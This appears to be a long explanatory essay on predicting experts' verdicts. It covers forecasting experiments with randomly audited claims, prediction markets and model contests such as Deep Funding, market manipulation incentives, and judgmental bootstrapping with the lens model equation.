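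The organisers also suggested that the early predictions may have helped mainly by adding uncertainty. This would weaken the result, because adding uncertainty to an overconfident estimate requires no knowledge of history or of Van Nostrand. For example, if the scale from 0% to 100% is divided into ten equal bands, a forecaster who gives 60% to the right band on half of the claims and 1% on the other half gets an average log score of −3.7. Mixing those estimates half and half with a flat distribution, which gives every band 10%, raises the average to −2.8, because the bad estimates gain much more than the good ones lose. The organisers noted in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* that mixing predictions with a flat distribution would have improved them. Van Nostrand's estimates would have been a fairer baseline if they had first been widened in this way. Without that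 comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from what the forecasters knew.

### Calculating the benefit and the cost

To find out whether the forecasters were worth their cost, the organisers compared the improvement they produced with the improvement from Van Nostrand's own research. They assumed that the mean of her final distribution for each claim was the true answer. Write mᵢ for that mean on claim i, wᵢ for the importance she had given the claim, and S(D, mᵢ) for the log score that a distribution D would get if mᵢ were the truth. The benefit is then

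Σ wᵢ [S(group, mᵢ) − S(first, mᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ [S(final, mᵢ) − S(first, mᵢ)],

where "first" is her three-minute estimate, "final" is her distribution after research, and "group" is the forecasters' average. Suppose that on a single claim these three score −4, −0.5 and −1. Her research gains 3.5 and the forecasters gain 3, so their benefit is 86% of hers.

The organisers estimated that the recruited forecasters cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* gives the resulting benefit-cost ratio as around 73% in one place and 72% in another. Either figure implies that the forecasters provided about 87% of the value of her research.

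The cost estimate is rough and based on a survey of the participants. It covers the value of their time, including the good they might otherwise have done with it, but leaves out the organisers' work. The organisers estimated that forecasters spent an average of 30 minutes on each claim. If all 19 had spent that long, they would have used nine and a half hours to replace 45 minutes of Van Nostrand's time. The 120% figure must therefore assume that only some of them worked on each claim, or that their time was worth much less than hers.

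Treating her mean as the truth affects the ratio in both directions. Her final distribution is scored at its own centre, so it does well even if she was wrong, which makes the forecasters look worse by comparison. But forecasters who shared her mistakes get full credit for them, and the forecasters came from circles where people knew and respected her work. The formula also doesn't match the forecasters' task. They were trying to predict her whole distribution, but the benefit depends only on how much probability they put at its mean. If she ended up very uncertain, a forecaster who predicted a narrow peak at her mean would score higher than one who predicted her uncertainty exactly.

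This difference probably explains why the crowdworkers' benefit was negative even though their log score was slightly better than that of Van Nostrand's first estimates. The organisers' best guess was that the crowdworkers captured the spread of her answers better than her first estimates had, but put less probability on the means.

### Was it worth doing?

With a ratio below 1, the organisers would have got more for their money by paying Van Nostrand to work extra hours, if she had the time. They replied that they had not tried to keep costs down, and described the experiment as an "existence proof" that such predictions were possible. They also argued that forecasters can work in parallel, so a group could cover far more claims in a month than she could, even at a somewhat higher price per claim.

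The ratio could also improve a lot. Suppose ten people forecast a claim at equal cost, and the first two provide half of the benefit. Stopping after those two would cost 24% as much as asking Van Nostrand and provide about 44% of the value, a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio for the full group would rise to about 3.6 if an hour of the evaluator's time cost five times as much as Van Nostrand's and nothing else changed. But the questions people bring to expensive experts are often harder, and amateurs may be worse at predicting the answers.

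The organisers worried about this too, and gave the example of a venture capitalist who invests in one start-up out of every 100. A crowd that always predicts "no investment" is right 99 times out of 100 but misses the only decision that matters. In the experiment, a claim's importance did not correlate with how hard it was to predict, though ten claims from one book are too few to settle the matter.

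A reader of the results asked what forecasting added to ordinary delegation. An employer with 100 questions could hire ten people, give them ten questions each and pay them based on the quality of their research. The organisers answered that the visible average, the competition and the record of everyone's accuracy should give forecasting an advantage over time. They could be right, but the experiment had no comparison group using ordinary delegation, so it can't show whether forecasting did better.

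It also barely tested rare audits. The organisers emphasised that they could make the chance of an audit as low as they liked, but they audited eight claims out of ten.

Running the system took a lot of work. Participants had to understand the scoring rule, the random draw and a special syntax for entering distributions. Even Van Nostrand found it difficult to turn a complicated opinion into a distribution, and the organisers wanted to give her a "distribution buddy" next time to interview her and work out the numbers. Writing clear questions was slow. Forecasters chose what to work on mostly by how interesting they found it, then by the payout, and last by how useful it was to the organisers.

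The payment rule also discouraged cooperation, because anyone who shared a useful fact improved the average they were trying to beat. Several forecasters wrote detailed comments anyway, possibly because they knew Van Nostrand would see them. The organisers also acknowledged that her reading the comments was a weakness, because the same evidence may have influenced both her answers and the predictions.

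The results matter only to people who trust Van Nostrand's judgement. Her reputation came from a long series of posts, and the organisers found it hard to convey to outsiders. They considered using several evaluators in future, or scoring evaluators on how well they predict what they will conclude after more research.

### Later trials

The following year, Nuño Sempere tried something similar, but had forecasters predict a crowd's reaction instead of an expert's verdict. He listed 20 small projects that he could carry out himself (Sempere 2020, *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*). Ten forecasters made 135 predictions of how many upvotes each project would receive on the Effective Altruism Forum or on LessWrong, a related discussion site. Sempere then carried out eight of the projects and published five. The table gives the group's forecasts for those five and their votes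 after one month.

| Project | Mean forecast | Median forecast | Middle 50% of forecast | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (a way of dividing credit) | 56 | 51 | 33–74 | 31 |
| Past technological projects with long-term goals | 51 | 46 | 28–68 | 49 |
| Review of two books on surveys | 42 | 35 | 19–59 | 27 |
| Accountability in supply chains | 40 | 34 | 15–57 | 22 |
| Literature that influenced the world | 42 | 30 | 17–60 | 20 |

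The forecasts were too optimistic, with means averaging 46 upvotes against an actual average of 30. They were much better at ranking the projects. The order by median forecast matches the order by actual votes, except that the top two are swapped, and only five of the 120 possible orders come that close. However, this result depends on which post is counted for the technology project, which led to two. Sempere chose afterwards to count the one with 49 votes. If he had counted the other, which had 20, the project would have tied for last place instead of coming first.

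Sempere blamed part of the optimism on his starting forecast, an average of several points of view. One was the record of his earlier posts, but he had written those because he expected them to be valuable. Another, the "Bent Cynic", assumed that things would go badly and scored better than every other point of view and all ten forecasters.

He also changed the payment rule to encourage people to share information. Half of each forecaster's reward depended on how much their own predictions improved on the starting forecast, and the other half on how much everyone else's did. He added prizes for useful comments, which made up around $100 of the $259 he paid out. One participant still tried to manipulate the results by entering high forecasts for the projects they wanted Sempere to carry out. There was an incentive to do this because he had planned to choose some of the projects by their forecasts.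 Choosing them all at random would have removed the incentive, but then the forecasts could not have helped him pick the best ones.

Upvotes were a poor substitute for an evaluator. Sempere rated the value of 25 randomly chosen forum posts from 1 to 10, and upvotes explained only about 27% of the variation in his ratings (a correlation of about 0.52). *NunoSempere's Quick takes* lists reasons for the mismatch, including that well-known authors and introductory material attract more votes. Sempere concluded that he should have asked forecasters to predict scores from several judges using shared criteria.

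In his next project, *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* (2020), Sempere rated Gooen's research posts to find out how hard it is to judge the value of research after the fact. One aim was to prepare for systems that would forecast such ratings. He found it feasible to compare the posts' value, and estimated that the work took him 10 to 30 hours. Another forecaster said that Sempere later asked him to assess about 150 project ideas more quickly, which took about five hours, or two minutes each. Neither exercise compared predictions with an evaluator's later verdicts.

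Evaluators can be inconsistent even with themselves. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had several people compare pieces of research two at a time and say how many times more valuable one was than the other. One of them, Misha Yagudin, rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratios multiply to 400, but when he compared the first work with the fourth directly, he said it was 33 times as valuable. For another pair, one route through the comparisons gave a ratio of 10 and another gave 50,000. The evaluators also disagreed with one another about particular works.

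Such inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict an evaluator. A forecaster who predicted that Yagudin would say 400 would have matched his chain of comparisons but missed his direct answer by a factor of 12. Organisers can reduce the problem by fixing the exact form of the question in advance. Evaluators can also take more care. Another participant, Gavin Leech, paid particular attention to consistency, and his answers were generally consistent.

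Later trials have tested related tasks. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes a pilot in which Metaculus and the Federation of American Scientists had people forecast the expected value of scientific projects. The task was harder because the proposals gave too little detail about methods and earlier research. Klotzbücher and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid experts.

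As of October 2026, there seems to be no larger replication of the 2019 experiment, although such trials often appear only as forum posts and are easy to miss. A better test might have ten forecasters predict 100 claims and an evaluator judge 20 of them at random. Only half of the forecasters would know who the evaluator was, and only half would see the running average. The evaluator would need 15 hours at 45 minutes per claim. The forecasters would need a total of 500 hours at 30 minutes per claim, which would cost $7,500 even at the crowdworkers' rate.

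## Can markets and open contests predict the verdict of a panel?

Markets have predicted the verdicts of expert panels moderately well, but in the best-documented trial a survey of the same people was about as accurate. Contests between computer models are newer, and they don't yet show much about how well the method works because they have relied on too few jurors, who disagreed too often.

### Trading on a judgement

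In a market on a judgement, traders buy contracts whose payout depends on the verdict, and the organiser cancels all trades on questions that nobody audits. Suppose a contract on one of Samantha's papers pays $1 for each point she gives it and costs $6.40. A trader who expects a score of 7.5 buys 100 contracts for $640. If Samantha reviews the paper and gives it 8, the trader receives $800 and makes $160. If she gives it 5, the trader loses $140. There is a 90% chance that she doesn't review it, in which case the trader gets the $640 back.

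With refunds, the price estimates the score Samantha would give a paper, but only if papers are drawn at random. If she tended to pick papers that looked weak, traders would take her choice of a paper as a sign that it was weak, and the price would fall below the score she would otherwise have given.

Refunds also make the bet less attractive. The trader expects to make $110 if Samantha reviews the paper, but the 90% chance of a refund reduces the expected profit to $11, and the $640 is tied up for the whole month. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a way to place larger bets with the same money. With 100 papers and ten audits, a trader could exchange $100 for a set of 100 vouchers, one for each paper. Each voucher pays $10 if Samantha reviews that paper and nothing otherwise, so the full set always pays $100. The trader can then use each voucher to bet on its paper's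 score. With vouchers, $100 is enough to bet $10 on every paper, but with refunds it is only enough to bet $1 on each.

A small market also needs somebody to trade with. Organisers often provide an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. A common formula, which Hanson designed, is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b),

where pᵢ is the price of a $1 contract on outcome i, qᵢ is the number of those contracts that traders hold, and b sets how much money it takes to move the prices. Apart from a constant, traders have paid in a total of C = b ln Σ exp(qⱼ/b), which means that ln pᵢ = (qᵢ − C)/b. Someone who buys contracts on outcome i pays the increase in C and receives the increase in qᵢ if i happens. Their profit in that case is

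b × (ln new price − ln old price).

This is b times the improvement in the log score, so the market maker pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast.

Suppose b is $100 and the market gives a paper a 50% chance of scoring 8 or more. A trader who believes the chance is 80% buys 139 contracts for $92, which raises the price to 80 cents. If Samantha reviews the paper, the trader makes $47 on a high score and loses $92 on a low one. The trader's expected profit is $19 if she is certain to review the paper, or $1.93 if she reviews one paper in ten. For that smaller profit to cover $20 of research on the paper, b would have to be about $1,040. The organiser could then lose up to b × ln 2, or $720, on each reviewed paper and $7,200 on all ten.

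The organiser's loss stays within this limit no matter how many people trade. However, a second trader who does the same research and also arrives at 80% earns nothing, because the price is already there. People therefore have a reason to trade early, but little reason to check others' work.

### Hanson's bets on future historians

Hanson's prestige markets would run for much longer. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, each paper has a small chance of being reviewed by historians in about 30 years. They would rank it against other papers of its time, considering the importance of its topic, the truth and originality of its claims, the strength of its arguments, its influence, and the influence it could have had with more attention. Several groups would do this without knowing about each other, and contracts would pay according to the paper's median rank.

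Few people want to wait 30 years for a payout. Hanson answers that traders can sell their contracts at any time, and that investors already trade 30-year bonds. But a trader who plans to sell after two years profits by predicting what other traders will believe at that point. This is close to predicting the historians' verdict only if later traders also take the historians seriously.

The historians would also have a reason to be careful. There would be perhaps a one-in-three chance that another group would re-examine their work 30 years later, and markets would estimate how far that group would agree with them. Hanson wants most of the historians to be young enough to be alive then, and to have a lot of money and status at stake.

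He also wants universities and journals to use the prices. A market could estimate how highly historians would rank a paper if a particular journal published it, and the journal could accept the papers with the best estimates. Such prices are easy to misread. If the journal usually accepts good papers, traders will expect any paper it accepts to be good, even if publication there doesn't affect the paper's rank.

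Nobody seems to have run these markets. Hanson suggested first paying separate teams of historians to rank randomly chosen scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago. This would show how much effort a reliable ranking takes and how closely the teams agree. If the teams often disagreed, even excellent traders could not predict the rankings well. Hanson's later version of the idea, in *Reforming Academic Incentives*, moves the verdict a hundred years into the future.

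### Forecasting the UK's research assessment

Scientists have bet on research for years, usually on whether a finding will hold up when others repeat the experiment. *Prediction Markets for Science* (Peng, 2015) discusses one such market, on studies from a large project to repeat psychology experiments. Those bets are settled by experiments, so they are weak evidence of how well traders predict judges.

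The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) offered a better test. Every few years, panels of academics grade the research that university departments submit, and the government uses the grades to help decide how to distribute funding. Each department's grades can be averaged into a score between 0 and 4. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, ran a market on the 2014 scores of 33 chemistry departments. They invited researchers and PhD students from all the UK's chemistry departments, but only 16 people took part. Each filled in a survey predicting every department's score, then had two weeks to trade with points worth £30. For each department they could bet on eight ranges of scores, such as 2.75 to 3.00, using the market maker described above.

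The table shows how closely four predictors matched the panels. The first column of figures is the ordinary correlation with the actual scores, and the second is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

| Predictor | Correlation of scores | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Average of the survey answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by self-rated knowledge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
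| Scores from the previous assessment, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The market was slightly better than the survey at ranking the departments but worse at predicting the gaps between them. Looking up the 2008 results would have worked about as well as either.

The market had smaller errors than the survey, but this was partly luck. All eight ranges started at the same price, which amounted to a forecast of 2.75 for every department. Trading was so thin that many forecasts stayed near this figure, which happened to be fairly close to the weaker departments' scores. Half of the departments had four traders or fewer. Nobody traded on Heriot-Watt or Queen's Belfast, so their forecasts stayed at exactly 2.75, and the panels gave them 3.01 and 2.93. If the starting forecast had been 2.0, the same thin trading would have produced much larger errors.

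The people surveyed also seem to have overlooked how departments would respond to the rules. A department could submit only some of its staff, which tended to raise its average score. Departments that submitted a smaller share of their staff tended to score higher than the survey had predicted, with a correlation of −0.68 between the share submitted and the actual score minus the predicted one. The people surveyed may have been rating each department's general reputation, while the panels saw only the work it chose to submit. The market's errors showed no clear sign of the same pattern.

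Munafo and colleagues suggested that a future REF could assess a random sample of departments in full and use a market to help extrapolate to the rest. This would make the REF an audit system like Samantha's. But they did not recommend replacing the assessment, because universities would be unlikely to accept funding based on a predicted score. Liverpool, for example, came second with a score of 3.50, but its predicted score was 2.85.

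Thomson (2022), in *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?*, describes a later project that used markets to assess individual pieces of research rather than departments. In six markets at three universities, academics predicted how their own department's practice panel would rate 170 pieces of work, mostly journal articles and similar outputs that the department might submit to the REF. The markets' predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the panels' ratings, and markets with more people and more trades tended to do better.

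A correlation of 0.48 means that the market explained about 23% of the variation in the panels' ratings. This helps modestly in estimating an average. With the best weighting of the predictions, 100 panel ratings plus the market would be about as precise as 130 panel ratings alone, provided the market covered many more papers than the panel.

The predictions also took about 50 minutes of staff time per piece of work. The average market had 13 participants, who each spent a total of 1 hour 50 minutes on 28 pieces. Some university representatives thought this was less efficient than asking a small panel to read the work. Thomson proposed using machine learning to sort out the clearly strong and clearly weak papers, a market for those in the middle, and a panel for papers on which the two disagreed.

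Simple statistics are a serious alternative to markets and contests. Balbuena (2018), in *The UK Research Excellence Framework and the Matthew effect*, trained a model on 79 universities and used it to predict the 2014 averages of 30 others. Three variables explained 88% of the variation: the number of publications in a large database, the entry grades of new students, and the share of students from state schools. Whole universities are easier to predict than single departments or papers, because much of the noise averages out. The result doesn't mean that the three variables could replace the panels, because if they determined funding, a university could raise its score by admitting different students, without doing better research.

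### Contests between models

Software developers have tried a design in which models compete to predict a jury's verdicts. The idea came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who described it as AI for the engine and humans for the steering wheel. Supporters call it "distilled human judgement". For example, a teacher with 1,000 assignments might grade 100 of them. Anyone could submit a model that graded all 1,000, and the model closest to the teacher on those 100 would set the other 900 grades. Like Samantha's predictors, entrants wouldn't know which assignments counted.

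The main application is Deep Funding, which distributes money to the free software that Ethereum relies on. The original plan was for models to weight about 4,300 software projects (repositories), while 50 to 70 jurors compared a sample of them. A juror would see two projects and say which was more valuable and by how many times, which is easier than dividing a budget among thousands of projects.

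The first completed trial was much smaller. According to Deep Funding's *Dependency Graph*, 45 jurors made more than 650 comparisons between 45 repositories. The repositories form only 990 pairs, so the jurors made about two comparisons for every three pairs. The trial therefore did little to test whether a few judgements can cover a very large number of questions. The organisers' progress report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, counts 30 contest entries and says that the winning model's weights determined how the money was divided. The project's page claims over 12,000 participants, which may include everyone who signed up.

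Models lost points for their squared distance from the jurors on a logarithmic scale. If a model gives project A a weight of 2% and project B a weight of 6%, it predicts that B is three times as valuable. If a juror says five times, the error is

(ln 3 − ln 5)² = 0.26.

If the juror says 999 times, the error is 33.7, so this one answer affects the result as much as about 130 ordinary answers. One juror did rate Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, as 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in it.

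The entrants' reports suggest that simple models did about as well as complicated ones. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin ignored all information about the projects and searched for the 45 weights that best fitted 374 of the jurors' comparisons. The average squared error was 4.22, so the model was typically off by a factor of about eight, even on the comparisons used to fit it. Much of this error must come from jurors contradicting each other, because no single set of weights can agree with both sides.

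Another entrant in the same thread used a neural network designed for data about connections. It reached the top ten on the provisional ranking but earned nothing on the final one, because it had fitted noise in the public comparisons. A team that joined with five hours left submitted a basic statistical fit as a starting point and was in first place. The team then tried leaving out inconsistent jurors, but this made its predictions worse, apparently because there were so few comparisons that even unreliable ones were useful.

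### How far the jurors agreed

Disagreement among jurors limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for collecting jurors' comparisons, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed about which project was more valuable 40% of the time. If each juror independently sides with the majority view with probability a, two jurors agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 60% when a is about 0.72. A model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match a single juror's choice at most about 72% of the time.

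Jurors agreed more often when the projects were less alike. Two jurors who compared the same pair of major projects chose the same one 63% of the time. For smaller pieces of software, which vary more in importance, they agreed 89% of the time, although this figure comes from only 28 pairs.

The jurors also exaggerated differences. Their median answer was that one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. The jurors could not see how their answers would affect the funding. After the organisers reconciled the 999-fold answer with the rest, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding, and nobody knows whether the juror intended that.

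The payouts also depended on the formula for combining the comparisons. *Deep Funding*, notes by someone who took part in both the contest and a market run alongside it, reports that a repository of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30% in the pilot, which jurors thought was too much. The organisers had used Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, to limit the effect of extreme answers. Duemelin's fit, which squared every error, gave the same repository 17%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the data, but the choice between two reasonable formulas could still move a large share of the money.

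The jurors also made these judgements quickly. The median time between answers was 2.8 minutes for major projects, compared with 45 minutes per claim for Van Nostrand. Predicting them well therefore means predicting what busy experts think after a few minutes. Jurors who took longer did not give clearly different answers, but they spent only a few extra minutes, so serious research might still have changed their answers.

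Later rounds had trouble finding jurors. The next round had $350,000 to distribute among 98 repositories and the software they depend on. Niemerg launched the app publicly in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. After about three months, about 50 people had logged in and about 20 had finished. Most of the useful answers came from people the organisers had contacted personally. By the time of the progress report, jurors had made about 200 comparisons between the main repositories, which form 4,753 possible pairs. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, David described the information from jurors as even sparser and weaker than before.

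Niemerg concluded that the main problem was motivation, and proposed funding a project only if someone connected with it completes the evaluation. This would produce more answers from people who know the software, but these jurors would gain from rating their own project highly and its rivals poorly.

To make the task easier, the app showed jurors AI-written summaries and suggested answers. It filled in a weight for each piece of software that a project depends on, and the project's maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven of these weights. One entrant, Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, based a prediction mainly on the pre-filled weights, reasoning that most jurors would probably change only a few. This was a sensible way to win, but a high score would mostly show that jurors had not changed the AI's weights. The organisers could avoid this by having some jurors work without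 suggestions and scoring the models only against those jurors' answers.

Niemerg had a language model imitate the ten most active jurors and was disappointed with the results. The simulated jurors tended to choose whichever project came first alphabetically, and to answer "five times" regardless of how far apart the projects were.

### Thin markets and the cost of subsidy

Deep Funding also ran a prediction market on the trial jurors' answers, in which traders and model builders bet more than $10,000. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with, and reported as good news that five made a profit and three made a small loss. This is weak evidence of skill, because the organisers had provided about $44,000 for the market maker and got back about $38,000. Traders as a group probably gained most of the $6,000 difference, so some of them were bound to make a profit whether or not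 they were skilled.

The organisers describe the $6,000 as the price of information, assuming that the market ended closer to the jurors' views than it started. They don't seem to have published a comparison that would confirm this. The participant asks in their notes why the jurors' comparisons could not determine the payments directly, without a market. This question is hard to answer for 45 projects with about 650 comparisons. A market is more useful for the thousands of smaller projects that no juror has considered, but it also costs more to run there.

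The trial used about $980 of liquidity per project and lost about $130 of it. Niemerg's list for the next round has 5,314 links between a project and a piece of software it uses. At the same rates, markets on all of them would need roughly $5.2 million of liquidity and lose about $700,000, twice what the round had to give away. The real cost could be much lower, because less money depends on each link and AI-generated starting prices leave less for traders to correct. But the organisers found that a single trade moves prices a long way when there is too little liquidity, and that trades hardly move them when there is too much.

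There was little trading to correct mistakes. When the organisers reported on the $350,000 round, model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades. The organisers' planned subsidy could also encourage reckless bets. Successful model builders would receive credit, keep any profit, and return only what was left if they lost. Suppose a builder bets $500 of credit with equal chances of doubling it or losing it all. The bet has no expected profit, but it is worth $250 on average to the builder, who keeps $500 half of the time and never pays for a loss.

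The participant's notes describe the same timing problem as in Samantha's market. Someone who enters early with a mediocre model can profit from obvious mistakes in the prices, which may leave little for someone who arrives later with a better model. This could drive away the best model builders. A contest that scores everybody on the same hidden answers doesn't have this problem.

### Manipulating prices and judges

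Traders who only want to make money have no reason to push a price away from the expected verdict, but a project whose funding depends on that price does. In Deep Funding, one set of markets estimates how much of a project's value comes from its own work and how much from software it depends on. Suppose a project has a $35,000 share and jurors would credit 80% of its value to its own work. It should then keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000 to the software it depends on. If it buys contracts until the price reaches 99%, it keeps $34,650.

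The organisers argue that attempts like this strengthen the system because other traders profit by betting against them, but that depends on the amounts involved. In a market with the formula above and b set to $1,000, pushing the price from 80% to 99% costs about $3,000. The contracts are worth about $2,570 if jurors settle on 80%, so the project loses $430 on the trade and hopes to gain $6,650 in funding. If jurors never assess the project, the trades cancel out and it loses nothing. A trader who pushes the price back to 80% can expect to make $430 if jurors assess the project. If the chance of an assessment is one in ten, the expected profit falls to $43, and few people would investigate a project for that amount.

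Yeung and colleagues have a better defence against manipulation. Anyone can pay for jurors to assess a project, and sharp price movements can also trigger an assessment. The jurors' verdict can then replace the market price, so a manipulator who draws attention gains nothing. This selective audit works best against large price movements. A team that raises its project's price by a few percentage points may go unnoticed, and the participant warns in their notes about purchases made just before the market closes.

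Traders who know the judges have another advantage. Suppose the true value of a project is w and jurors tend to misjudge it by β. Traders who know this tendency will push the price to w + β. Yeung and colleagues want to keep the jurors' identities secret until trading ends. If traders have no idea what β is, the best they can do is trade on w, and the market may then be more accurate than the small jury.

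Secrecy keeps traders from anticipating personal quirks, such as one juror's loyalty to a former employer, but not a bias that most possible jurors share. Traders know that the jurors will come from the Ethereum community, and the organisers have published hundreds of the earlier comparisons. If people in that community generally overrate famous projects, traders will price those projects too high.

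A dispute on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency betting site, shows how far a verdict can differ from what traders thought they were betting on. In 2025 they bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputed results to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. The token holders voted "no". People who had bet on "yes" could argue that he had worn a suit, but they lost their money because the payout depended on the vote.

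UMA's voters can hold bets on the questions they decide, and they lose a small part of their stake if they vote against the majority. This penalty gives each voter a reason to vote as they expect the others to, as in the consensus-based auditing that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe. An independent judge such as Samantha would not have this incentive, but she would also have had difficulty with the vague question, which needed a definition of "suit" before anybody placed a bet.

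Deep Funding's verdicts also depend on a small group. Anyone with a registered Ethereum name can compare projects in the app, so a trader could become a juror and support their own bet. A committee of three guards against this by accepting only comparisons with good explanations. But traders then have to predict the committee's choices as well as the jurors' answers, and anyone who wants to bribe the committee needs to persuade only two of its members.

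Hanson's plan for historians would be harder to corrupt. If five separate groups each ranked a paper and the median counted, a briber would have to win over three groups to be sure of controlling the result. The briber also wouldn't know decades in advance who would be in them. Deep Funding can't wait decades, but it could choose its jurors at random after trading closes, bar them from betting, and have more than one panel assess the projects with the most money at stake.

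## Why can a simple model of an expert be more accurate than the expert?

A simple equation that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert because it applies the expert's usual way of weighing the facts to every case. People get tired, bored and distracted, and they may judge the same case differently on Monday and on Friday. The expert has the advantage when the equation leaves out something that matters.

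Researchers call the technique *judgmental bootstrapping*. It is unrelated to the bootstrap in statistics, which resamples data. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice President of the United States, suggested using linear equations to work out how judges rate corn, according to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979).

### Turning judgements into an equation

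Suppose Samantha has reviewed 100 papers. An organiser records three facts about each: whether the authors published their analysis plan in advance, how many alternative explanations they tested, and how many people they studied. Linear regression then finds the weights that come closest to reproducing her scores. The result might be

predicted score = 3 + 1.5 × plan + 0.5 × alternatives + 0.8 × thousands of people,

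where "plan" is 1 if the authors published one and 0 if they did not. A paper with a published plan, two tested alternatives and 1,000 participants gets 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.8 = 6.3. The organiser can calculate this for papers Samantha has never seen. It doesn't matter whether she thinks in this way, as long as the equation comes close to her scores.

*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that in many studies, simple models of experts made predictions similar to the experts' own, and that in three studies the models improved companies' production decisions.

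### Clinicians and an admissions committee

Some professionals seldom learn whether they were right, such as a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges how much danger each caller is in. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such professionals' predictions could improve without any data on outcomes. To test this, he needed a task where he knew the outcomes.

Goldberg used records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, based only on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Goldberg fitted a separate equation to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked how well the ratings and the equations matched the diagnoses.

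The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The task should have favored the psychologists, because clinicians believed that the pattern among the scores mattered more than the individual scores, and a linear equation ignores such patterns.

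Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modelling a typical psychologist. A model of this average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little to correct. However, averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient, while using a model leaves them free to do other work.

Dawes found a similar advantage in a 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. In 1969, the psychology faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. This is weaker evidence than Goldberg's. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 students to calculate the 0.19, and the true figure could plausibly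 be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted everyone in the study, so Dawes couldn't measure how well it recognised applicants who would have failed.

### The lens model equation

Whether the expert or the model is more accurate depends on four quantities. Psychologists combine them in the *lens model equation*, which Tucker put into its usual form in 1964:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

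The name comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people judge something they can't see directly from a set of imperfect clues. The terms are all correlations:

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between their judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcomes, meaning how well the best linear equation in the listed facts can match them.
- Rₛ is the expert's consistency, meaning how well a linear equation in the same facts can match their judgements.
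- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two equations. It is high when the expert gives the facts roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgements that the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert tends to be right to depart from their usual rule.

The formula follows from how regression works. Regression splits the outcomes into a part that the facts explain and a remainder, and it splits the judgements in the same way. Neither remainder correlates with any of the facts, so neither correlates with the explained parts. Judgements and outcomes can therefore agree only through their explained parts, which the first term measures, or through their remainders, which the second term measures. The bootstrapping model uses only the explained part of the judgements, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

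Suppose Samantha is predicting how well a paper's findings will hold up over the next decade. She weighs the listed facts almost perfectly (G = 0.95), the facts are moderately informative (Rₑ = 0.6), and she is fairly consistent (Rₛ = 0.75). If C is 0, her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.43, and the model's is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The model is more accurate because it leaves out her departures from her own rule, which are pure noise in this case.

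Now suppose she also notices signs of careless data handling, which are not on the list, and this raises C to 0.4. The second term adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.21, so her accuracy is 0.64. The model's accuracy is still 0.57, so she is now more accurate than the model. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.27.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, and insight that the model did not capture raised it by about 0.05. The net loss is close to the model's small advantage.

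Correlations don't reflect some mistakes. If Samantha scored every paper two points too high, r would stay the same, and a model of her would also score papers two points too high.

### How much models gain, and when experts win

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that bootstrapping would improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and that people could therefore apply it "blindly" where outcomes were missing or vague. Later reviews confirm that it improves judgements on average, but give less support for using it blindly with real experts.

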